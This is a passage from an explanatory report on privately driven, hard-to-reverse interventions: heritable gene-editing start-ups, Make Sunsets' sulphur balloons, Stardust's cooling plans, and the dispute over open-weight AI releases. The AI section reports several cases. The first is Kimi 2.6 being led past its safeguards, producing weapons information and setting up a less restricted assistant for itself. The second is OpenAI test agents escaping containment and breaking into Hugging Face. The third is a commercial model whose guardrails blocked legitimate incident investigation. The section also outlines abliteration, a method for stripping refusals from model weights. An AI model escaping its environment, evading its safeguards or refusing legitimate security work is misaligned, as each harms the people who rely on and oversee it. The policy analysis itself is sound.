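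The Broad Institute in Massachusetts also restricts heritable editing through its written licences for two newer editing methods, which forbid using them for heritable changes. This could restrain a company that needs one of these methods and can't easily hide its use, but non-profit institutions and government agencies don't need a written licence for internal research.

### The companies of 2025 and 2026

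For several years after the trial, hardly anyone said openly that they wanted to make more gene-edited babies. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, did in 2019, but his country's health ministry called the idea premature. In 2025, several American companies appeared within months of one another.

Preventive, in San Francisco, had the most money. KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* reported that it had raised almost $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company says it won't begin human trials until it has established that editing is safe. But Business Standard (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Preventive was considering places such as the United Arab Emirates because of the American ban.

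Two others soon closed. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company that advertised its interest in intelligence as well as health, stopped work in late 2025. So did Manhattan Genomics in New York, which had briefly called itself the Manhattan Project. A news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against heritable editing, attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. Neither seems to have closed because of a regulator or a change of heart, so the closures are weak evidence of how strong the norm is.

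Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. She had been in a relationship with He Jiankui after his release from prison, but says he has no part in the business. In its launch statement, Origin Genomics promised to work only in the United States, under independent ethical review, and described itself as "solely focused on research". Tie told NPR she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban.

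Her critics suspect she may not wait for Congress. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a post on the campaign group's blog, Biopolitical Times, says she has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around federal restrictions. If so, that fits poorly with her promise to persuade regulators first.

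Origin's work so far is on cells. Its scientists extract stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools can correct a mutation. One couple who donated embryos, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, are also investors. Nicole inherited a condition that causes growths in the digestive system and often leads to cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of fertility treatment, the couple had one healthy embryo, but she miscarried.

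The Ezras' case shows why counting only the couples who can't have a healthy embryo understates the demand for editing. Screening can work for them in principle, but they may run out of embryos or give up first. Editing, though, would also expose healthy embryos to risk, because most methods inject the editing tool soon after fertilisation, before anyone can test which embryos carry the mutation.

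A few desperate couples won't make a large business, and some people in the field say openly that they want a different one. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded a company called Nucleostream, showed a slide stating that heritable modification "is Only for Enhancement". Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the companies are really aiming at baby improvement and are not being honest about it. Tie denies this, and nothing Origin has published contradicts her. But a company that proved editing safe for disease would make it easier for others to sell it for height or intelligence, whatever its founder intended. (Intelligence depends on so many genes that editing may not do much to change it.)

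### Holding, for now

Nobody has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since He Jiankui's three. That is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that the norm has held. The public learned of the twins because he wanted credit for them, and a clinic that wanted only paying customers might not disclose such births.

Most of the official statements have given safety as a main reason to wait, but the technology is getting safer. Newer methods can change DNA without cutting both strands. Undark cites a study of one such method, prime editing, in which unintended insertions and deletions fell below one in every 500 edits, though in ordinary body cells, not embryos. In 2026 two studies used another, base editing, on human embryos with greater precision than before. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved, told Hunt that she had thought the idea "a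 non-starter" six years earlier but now thinks it could be possible. Mosaicism remains a serious obstacle, but Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has moved from a university to a fertility start-up, believes a well-funded team could solve it for particular diseases in a few years.

If safety were the only objection, the norm would end when the evidence was good enough, and perhaps it should. But the organisers of the 2023 international summit on genome editing also objected that society had not finished debating the matter. That condition is much harder to meet, or even to measure. Berry cited a 2020 Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, and Armstrong has pointed to similar Pew results. But the 2020 survey gives governments no clear direction, because majorities in 16 of those countries also considered research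 on gene editing a misuse of technology.

So the norm mainly buys time, as a moratorium is meant to, and governments have used some of that time to pass laws. Those laws work best against clinics in the country that passed them. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who now advises companies and government agencies, fears "genome-editing tourism", and Berry told the Berkeley meeting that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within one to two years. If a couple returned with an edited baby, their government could perhaps prosecute them, but it could not undo the edit.

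## Private releases into the stratosphere since 2022

Unlike He Jiankui, who hid his experiment, the American company Make Sunsets advertises its own. It fills weather balloons with sulphur dioxide and helium and lets them rise until they burst in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 km up. The gas is supposed to cool the Earth from there. Customers pay by the gram on the company's website. The company needed no permission for its first launches, but the method would change the climate for everyone if it ever worked on a large scale.

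### How particles cool the Earth

Stratospheric aerosol injection means putting reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the upper atmosphere. Scientists know most about sulphur dioxide because volcanoes release it too. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tons of it into the stratosphere, where it formed particles that cooled the planet by about 0.3°C for a couple of years. These figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequent Questions* page on geoengineering.

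Sulphur pollution from burning fossil fuels also reflects sunlight and may be hiding about 0.5°C of warming, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), but it falls as acid rain within days or weeks. Particles in the stratosphere typically last 12 to 18 months, so each tonne cools the planet more. Somebody still has to keep replacing them for as long as people want the cooling.

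The amount of sunlight involved is small. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, estimate that reflecting about 1% of it would offset the heat trapped by all the greenhouse gas that has built up since 1850. (They work for Stardust, a company that hopes to sell the technology to governments.)

But reducing sunlight does not cancel all the effects of rising carbon dioxide. Sulphate particles can damage the ozone layer and warm the stratosphere, and the oceans would keep getting more acidic. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes a long-running comparison of climate models in which average rainfall fell when temperatures were held steady while carbon dioxide rose. Another set of simulations produced uneven cooling, possibly with a patch of warming over the North Atlantic. The effect on farming is less clear.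 Waxman and colleagues say that most studies predict no significant fall in global crop production, partly because plants use scattered light well.

A small test can't settle these questions, as Waxman and colleagues acknowledge, because a release too small to affect the climate can't show how the climate would respond. Natural swings in regional weather could hide even a full programme's effects for years or decades. A country whose rains failed might blame the programme, and neither the country nor the programme's operators could easily prove their case.

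A large programme would also be dangerous to stop. Suppose it had offset 1°C of warming for decades, while carbon dioxide kept accumulating, before a war or financial collapse ended it. The particles would fall out within a year or two, and much of the offset warming would return far faster than it had built up, an effect scientists call termination shock.

### Balloons and cooling credits

Luke Iseman took the idea for Make Sunsets from *Termination Shock*, Neal Stephenson's novel in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the sky. Iseman had worked at Y Combinator, a company that trains and funds start-ups, and was not a climate scientist. In 2022, in Baja California, Mexico, he burned sulphur in a pot, pumped the gas into a balloon, added helium and let it go. That autumn he and Andrew Song opened an online shop. After Mexico objected to the launches, they moved to the United States.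 According to Poulin, they released balloons there in Nevada and California.

The company sells "cooling credits". Each credit pays for one gram of sulphur dioxide, which the company claims offsets the warming from about one tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Carbon dioxide can stay in the air for centuries, so offsetting one tonne for a hundred years would take a hundred credits, one a year, and the balloon launches would have to continue for all that time.

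On one occasion the company drove to a hillside in California to fill orders for 1,700 credits, which it had sold for $2,200. At one gram each, that is 1.7 kg of gas, and it fitted in one balloon. Compared with Pinatubo's 20 million tons, it was roughly one part in ten billion. (Some accounts put the eruption nearer 15 million tonnes, which makes little difference here.)

The amounts released are still tiny. SRM360's entry *Make Sunsets* lists more than 160 balloons and 140 kg of sulphur dioxide released since February 2023. By November 2025 the company claimed over 200 balloons and 200,000 credits, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*. That many credits would be 200 kg, or about a hundred-millionth of what Pinatubo released. If the cooling scaled in proportion, it would be three billionths of a degree, too little for any instrument to detect.

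Pinatubo also provides a rough check on the credits, which assume that each gram offsets a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Twenty million tons is about 20 trillion grams, so the eruption should have offset 20 trillion tonnes for a year, or about 500 years of emissions at the present rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year. That should have cancelled all the warming since 1850, but the planet cooled by only 0.3°C. The comparison is a little unfair to the company, because the oceans had no time to respond fully and particles from a big eruption clump together and reflect less per gram. Still, a tonne per gram looks too generous.

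### An objection about precedent

Make Sunsets' releases are close to symbolic, so critics can hardly complain that they have damaged the climate. Critics can say that the company sells something nobody has verified, and Poulin reports that researchers and environmentalists mostly oppose the launches because they discredit more careful work. The main dispute is over whether a company may start altering the climate because it thinks it should, and who will copy it.

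Iseman would probably agree that the launches set a precedent. He has said that they make it more likely that others will do the same, which is part of their purpose. His investors and customers tend to argue that a small benefit is still a benefit, as with planting one tree.

The legitimacy objection applies to Make Sunsets even at its small scale. Industry already puts vastly more sulphur into the air without a global vote, and that sulphur also cools the planet, so the amount of gas can't be the whole objection. But governments regulate sulphur pollution and have spent decades trying to reduce it, while Make Sunsets releases sulphur in order to change the climate and wants to release much more.

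### Did Mexico ban it?

In January 2023 Mexico's government announced that it would ban outdoor experiments of this kind. According to Geoengineering Monitor, the government's reasons were that the technique does nothing to reduce greenhouse gas emissions and would have unequal effects on health, the environment and communities.

Many people took the announcement for a law. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Mexico issued a ban, and a press release from EPA (2025) called Make Sunsets "already banned in Mexico". But EPA's *Frequent Questions* page, last updated in August 2026, describes only a plan to develop a strategy for a ban and adds that Mexico has not finalised any new regulations. The page is more specific and probably right. The company did leave Mexico because of the announcement, but it carried on in another country.

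### The EPA asks questions

On 15 April 2025 the EPA demanded information from Make Sunsets under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, and gave the company 30 days to reply. The agency said it did not know where the company launched its balloons or where it got the gas. Lee Zeldin, the EPA administrator, said the business showed how "climate extremism has overtaken common sense". SRM360 notes that some experts suspected the demand had more to do with politics than air quality.

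The company replied that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide. The EPA called this "an extraordinarily low amount" in *Government Action*, a page from July 2025. But it was reviewing whether any of its existing powers would let it halt the launches, especially if they grew, or whether Congress would have to pass a new law.

American pollution law mostly deals with quantities that could hurt someone. EPA officials have said that whether the Clean Air Act covers a release can depend on the material and the amount. Releases this small are therefore hard to regulate as pollution, even if the main worry is what they might lead to.

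Twenty months after the demand, Make Sunsets was still in business, though Song had moved to an advisory role in February. Green Prophet (2026), an environmental news site, had found no federal order closing the company by 2 December 2026, but warned that this did not amount to official approval. Make Sunsets reported $527,318 in cash. It made its first monthly profit in October, but in November it took in $10,328 and spent $24,904. It estimated that its money would last 13 months, so it may well run out before any government stops it.

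### A reporting law from the 1970s

One federal law, the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972, clearly does apply. It requires anyone who tries to change the weather or the atmosphere in the United States to tell the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at least ten days beforehand. Congress had cloud seeding in mind, the release of particles from aircraft or ground equipment to encourage rain or snow, but NOAA's lawyers concluded that the law also covers attempts to block sunlight.

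GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the reporting system worked badly. NOAA's public database held 1,084 reports in February 2025, four of which described solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight or letting more heat escape). From a sample, GAO estimated that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error and that about a third lacked the required map. NOAA did not look for missing reports. It asked one solar geoengineering operator to file retroactively only after hearing about the launches from others, and the operator said it had not known that the law applied.

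The forms have hardly changed since 1974 and don't suit stratospheric releases. They call for a map showing a target area and an untreated control area for comparison. Someone seeding clouds over one mountain range can leave the next one untreated as a control, but someone trying to cool the whole planet has no control area.

Deliberately failing to report can bring a fine of up to $10,000, but NOAA told GAO that it had never imposed one. Some EPA officials first heard of the database while preparing to demand information from a solar geoengineering operator. If they had known about it earlier, they might have learned more about the launches before asking.

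GAO recommended that NOAA put its procedures in writing, improve its instructions and do more to tell operators about the law, and NOAA agreed. These changes would improve the record but would not give anyone the power to refuse a launch. NOAA asked GAO to make clear that NOAA oversees the reporting, not the activities themselves. In *GOP lawmakers question federal oversight of sunlight-blocking tech*, Hiar (2026) describes the one-page form as the only legal requirement for such projects. The leaders of a House committee signed a letter asking NOAA for a briefing on its supervision, but the committee never formally sent the letter.

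### State bans and international rules

Several American states have gone further than the federal government. Tennessee banned deliberate attempts to alter sunlight, weather or temperature in 2024. Florida followed in June 2025, and Hiar reports that Louisiana has a ban too. By May 2026, legislators had proposed bans in 37 states. GAO found that some enacted laws set penalties as high as $100,000 per violation.

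A state can deny a company a launch site, but that does not protect its residents from the effects of a launch elsewhere. Particles that stay up for a year or more drift far from where they were released, so a large release over California would reach the sky above Florida. Make Sunsets could keep launching outside Florida without breaking that state's law, and Iseman has said that if California stopped him he would move elsewhere, possibly to a boat at sea. The broader bans also cover scientists who want to test whether the idea is safe.

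There are even fewer international rules. EPA found no global framework for such research or deployment as of July 2025, though several agreements touch on the subject. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which had discouraged ocean fertilisation in 2008, adopted a moratorium in 2010 on geoengineering that may affect biodiversity and reaffirmed it in 2024. The European Union's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium in December 2024. European foreign ministers signalled at a meeting in April 2026 that the field needed rules, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate*.

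The United Nations has moved slowly. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) reported that in March 2026 the UN human rights office was asking for comments on how climate technologies, including solar geoengineering, might affect people's rights. That request does not bind Make Sunsets or the country it launches from.

### The experiment that asked first

In 2015, years before Make Sunsets released particles into the stratosphere, Harvard scientists began a project to do the same, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A balloon would release a little chalk dust, and instruments would measure how the dust spread and how much light it reflected. Unlike Make Sunsets, the team sought outside review and announced its plans beforehand.

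Harvard's project never released the dust. The Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, and several environmental groups opposed a test flight over Sweden, and the team dropped it in 2021. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the Saami thought the plan violated their philosophy towards the Earth and did nothing about the causes of climate change. Harvard abandoned the whole project in 2024.

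An experiment in California was also stopped that year. A team from the University of Washington had started spraying salt water from an old aircraft carrier at Alameda to test equipment for making clouds over the sea more reflective. City officials shut it down after 20 minutes, and the mayor said she had first heard of it from the media. Documents later suggested that the researchers hoped to follow it with a test over 3,900 square miles of ocean. The team had not properly sought the city's permission, but it worked openly enough for the city to find out and stop the experiment.

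The scientists who consulted people therefore launched nothing, while Make Sunsets, which consulted nobody, has launched some 200 balloons. This plainly creates a bad incentive. One lawyer who had given a six-figure sum to the Harvard programme lost patience with it and became a Make Sunsets customer. The public also lost information, because SCoPEx would have measured its particles, while SRM360 classes the company's launches as non-scientific.

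The people who stopped SCoPEx were not necessarily wrong. Consultation is meaningless if the answer can never be no. They feared mainly that research would make the technology easier to deploy later, rather than that the chalk itself would do harm, and a safe test flight would not have addressed that concern. A better criticism is that the refusal applied only to those who had asked.

Public money is now going into more tests. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of ambitious research, has committed £57 million to 26 projects running from 2026 to 2029, including a few small outdoor experiments. Researchers' opinions also seem to be shifting, or at least becoming easier to voice. Hundreds had earlier signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of the field. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day conference in Reykjavik on deliberate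 intervention in the climate, though Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported that they were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

### Stardust's customers

Stardust Solutions also wants to make a business of cooling the planet, but it plans to wait until a government commissions the work. Yanai Yedvab and Amyad Spector, nuclear physicists who used to work for the Israeli government, founded it in 2023 with Eli Waxman, another physicist. According to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), the company has raised $75 million. It is developing its own particle, systems for spreading the particle from aircraft, and ways to monitor the results. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025) reports that the company aims to patent the particle.

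*Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Stardust's leaders have consistently said they would allow its technology to be used only if a national government judged it safe and necessary. One of the company's papers calls deployment "premature". This position is much more cautious than that of Make Sunsets. But one government's approval would still leave out every other country affected, just as Old Massett's vote left out everyone else who depended on the Pacific. Waxman and colleagues accept that governments should regulate deployment and that doing so requires international cooperation.

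In April 2026 the company published its principles and a list of safety requirements. The particles should be safe to breathe at the levels that reach the ground. Operators should be able to start and stop the cooling gradually, and to adjust it within about a month over regions roughly 1,000 km across. A gradual stop would avoid termination shock if whoever was in charge could still choose how to stop.

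SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* collected reactions from specialists, most of whom were unimpressed. Shuchi Talati, who runs the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, a non-profit that works on governance of the technology, objected that Stardust had written its own rules with no independent check and was still keeping its particle secret. Marianna Linz, a stratospheric physicist, thought many of the principles were reasonable but said the company was clearly violating them by sharing so little of its research. In *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM*, Talati's group also accuses Stardust of outdoor activity without public consultation.

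The company partly addressed this in May, when it revealed that its particles are spheres of amorphous silica half a micron wide, according to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*. Scientists previously had to sign non-disclosure agreements to study the technology. Yedvab has also promised to open the work to independent validation, which matters more than identifying the material.

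The financial incentive will be harder to remove. Janos Pasztor, a former climate official whom Stardust hired to advise it on governance, pointed out in SRM360's *Governance recommendations for Stardust* that investors will earn a return only if somebody eventually buys the technology. Yedvab answers that governments may need it within a decade, and that it would be irresponsible not to have done the engineering by then. He has a point, since governments buy vaccines from companies that profit from them. But a vaccine maker has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse approval, and Stardust has no such regulator.

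### Could a private actor cool the planet?

Stardust talks of spraying millions of tons of particles, a scale Make Sunsets could not reach with anything like its present methods. Even a modest programme of one million tonnes a year would take about 590 million balloons carrying 1.7 kg each, or 1.6 million a day. Balloons that each carried 100 kg would reduce that to about 27,000 a day, still an enormous operation and hard to run without attracting attention.

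Aircraft would be more practical, but few organisations could build and protect the fleet. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, consider a programme that lowers global temperatures by 1°C by mid-century. It would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft, and they think only ten countries could manage that. On their analysis, only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition from other governments. This supports Armstrong's doubt that a single city could do it.

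Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider a different route, in which many campaign groups or individuals each send up small high-altitude balloons. They conclude that this appears technically possible and economically feasible, and that governments might find it very costly to control. Some governments might tolerate or secretly sponsor it.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Horton and colleagues ask who could cool the planet quickly and by a large amount, and a scattered movement would struggle to do either. Such a movement would also need funding and a steady supply of gas and balloons, and governments could interfere with all of these without finding every launch site. Secret help from a state would make the scheme much more plausible, but it would no longer be purely private. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026),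 from Harvard's climate institute, Salata, also reports a finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

A company is more likely to equip a willing government than to cool the planet alone. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and businesses increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. Governments would find it easiest to object early. If Make Sunsets closed tomorrow, its sulphur would be gone within a couple of years, with no noticeable change in temperature. A programme large enough to affect temperatures noticeably would be much harder to end, because stopping it abruptly could do more damage than letting it continue.

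## Open-weight AI releases and the response so far

A published model lasts for as long as anyone keeps a copy of its weights, whereas sulphur in the stratosphere needs constant replacing. A developer can switch off a hosted model at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that they stayed off for nearly three weeks. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using the models after it closed its own service.

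### What the developer decides and what it gives up

A developer that publishes weights mostly decides alone how thoroughly to test the model first and what result would be bad enough to stop the release. It also chooses the release date, the licence, and which dangerous subjects, if any, to leave out of the training data. It can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it.

A company that hosts a model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters and can also remove the trained refusals. In one common method, abliteration, the user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, finds the pattern that goes with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it. This takes far less computing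 power than training a model.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 results. Many are probably variants of the same few models, but Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

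Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported accounts that misused its models. The publisher of an open-weight model has no accounts to ban. It can forbid such uses in its licence, but it can enforce those terms only against people it can find, and they are unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

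In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of English. It published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months, and published the largest in November after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but it had no way to recall the versions people had already downloaded.

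Meta tried to limit access in a different way. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week someone had posted the files on a public forum. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. It roughly matched one of OpenAI's best models on several tests of mathematics and programming, and its licence allowed almost any use. OpenAI followed in August with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

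By 2026 Chinese companies dominated open-weight AI. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls their models the global default for developers who want downloadable weights, and names Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek as common starting points. American companies also publish open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, but the institute complains that they do so irregularly, which makes it hard for other businesses to plan around them.

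In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model that alarmed Washington. It approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By Moonshot's own results, K3 still trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

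Open models seem to trail closed ones by a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at about three months in October 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on Anthropic's website in July 2026 that training on the outputs of American models could bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of them. The average gap on general tests may not hold for a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. But if the gap stays this short, a company that keeps a dangerous capability behind a hosted service should expect somebody else to be able to publish a model with a similar capability within a year.

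### The evidence of harm

There is much more public evidence of what people can get open models to produce than of actual damage. In a week-long exercise in 2026, a researcher at Mindgard got past the safeguards on Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, by interfering with its standing instructions. The model then produced information on weapons and attacks, and set up an assistant for itself with fewer restrictions.

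This is worrying but doesn't prove much about open weights. The researcher never had to edit the weights, and people get past the safeguards of closed models too. Nor is a dangerous-sounding answer necessarily correct, or much more useful than what a determined person could already find. (Mindgard also sells protection against such attacks.)

A trial by the research group Active Site came closer to measuring real danger. In mid-2025 it randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models of the time or only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

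Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the result depends on a few people. Even if AI help had doubled the success rate, a trial this size would have missed the effect more than half the time. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though chance could explain the difference.

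The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't show how much a model from late 2026 would help, and the best open models are now probably stronger than the ones those beginners used. It also didn't include people with laboratory training, who might benefit more.

Anthropic can publish the misuse it finds among people using Claude, but Moonshot cannot compile the same kind of report on people who run Kimi on their own machines. A lack of known cases is therefore less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one.

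### What an open model did for Hugging Face

The best-known example of a benefit came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to use a leading commercial model to work out what the agents had done, but the provider's guardrails blocked the work, as The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports. According to CBS News, the guardrails flagged the investigators' analysis of the attack as an attack itself.

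Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to review more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*.

Supporters of open weights emphasized that closed models carried out the break-in and an open one helped to investigate it. But the problem came from how one provider had set its guardrails, and that provider could have fixed it by loosening restrictions for known security teams. That wouldn't have helped a victim who hadn't signed up beforehand or whom the provider didn't trust. An open model was available at once to anyone, but that would include an intruder.

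Other benefits are less dramatic but reach more people. The Manhattan Institute explains that any company with enough computers can offer an open-weight model to customers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that users can also keep a model running if its developer withdraws it or changes the terms. The businesses that lost Fable 5 in June would have valued that protection, which comes from the same permanence that makes a bad release impossible to correct.

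### The letter of July 2026

After K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On 22 July an association of small technology companies wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups, arguing that many of them needed cheap foreign models to survive (AI Central, *Cui Bono*).

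Two days later a group led by the chipmaker Nvidia published a letter of its own, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. The signatories argued that open weights let universities, public bodies and small firms build on advanced models without training one or paying top prices for every task. They also argued that customers could avoid depending on a single supplier.

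The signatories also defended open weights on safety grounds. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if the world relies on a few of them, a failure in any one could cause widespread harm. With open weights, many people can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories added that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are about as capable.

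The letter discusses the risk more openly than its title suggests. Its signatories accepted that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they thought prohibition was the wrong response. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", treat distillation as a normal technique, and use narrower legal measures against companies that unlawfully copy closed models.

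Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed the letter at the start, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign at first. Axios had published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) on 22 July, before the letter came out. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Amazon's cloud business joined on the Tuesday, although its chief executive said that parts of the letter needed further definition, as Capital Brief reports. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

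Signing required very little of the signatories. On 27 July Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members are supposed to develop and share tools for AI safety and security. More than 30 companies joined, but Shivam points out that Google and OpenAI, which had just endorsed the general case for openness, did not.

Both sides also had money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could raise chip sales for companies such as Nvidia. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if cheaper rivals disappeared. These interests don't show that either side's arguments are wrong, but they are a good reason not to count signatures as independent expert opinions.

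### Anthropic's reasons for not signing

Amodei replied on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed with the letter on access and customer control, and partly agreed with it on competition.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military domination or repression. Whether the weights are public makes little difference to that threat, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may carry more of this risk than closed ones. But he argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate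 American businesses.

Amodei refused to accept two of the letter's claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly with ordinary materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions. (He asked governments to require those tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, alongside tighter limits on chip exports and large-scale distillation.)

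This is the most important disagreement in the dispute, and the answer probably differs by field. A software company that learns of a flaw can sometimes send out a repair within days, so good tools may well help defenders more than attackers there, but nobody can distribute immunity to a disease that way. The letter's signatories argued mostly from software security and Amodei mostly from biology, so both could be right about their own examples.

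### What his critics answered

In Techdirt (2026), Mike Masnick accused Amodei of opposing a ban on open models while asking for measures that would cripple them anyway. He argued that if tests can catch dangerous capabilities, it doesn't matter how a model acquired them, so a campaign against distillation hurts cheaper competitors without improving safety. He also warned that compulsory testing could become a paperwork exercise that only the largest companies could afford.

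Masnick's first point overlooks Amodei's main reason for wanting to restrict distillation, which was to slow the Chinese government down. Testing models for dangerous capabilities would not do that. Masnick's warning about cost is stronger, though Amodei had said he supported exempting less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups.

Masnick also appealed to the history of open-source software, where publishing code has often helped people find and fix flaws sooner. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can read source code and see a mistake, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights that way. Outsiders can still learn a lot by experimenting on the model directly, as safety researchers do.

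The programmer who writes as antirez agreed with Amodei that AI may soon be very dangerous, but called open weights the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, before a new model is public. A closed model is also only a few terabytes, so one employee with access could leak it, which would have the same effect as an open release. He added that companies at least test open models before publishing them, and that similar models have usually been available through hosted services for a while by then.

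The leak of LLaMA's weights supports his point about leaks. But a company can try to prevent a leak, while an open release is certain to give everyone the weights. The risk of leaks is a reason to guard closed models better, and it does little to show that releasing a dangerous model would be safe. His sharpest complaint, which applied to both sides, was that a few chief executives are making choices for humanity that nobody selected them to make.

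The quarrel continued into August, when David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences (Fortune, 2026).

### European duties and the open-source exemption

The European Union has the most detailed law on the subject. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation for regulators, provide information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open models from the first two requirements. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its structure and use.

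The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Whether or not it publishes the weights, the developer must then tell the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

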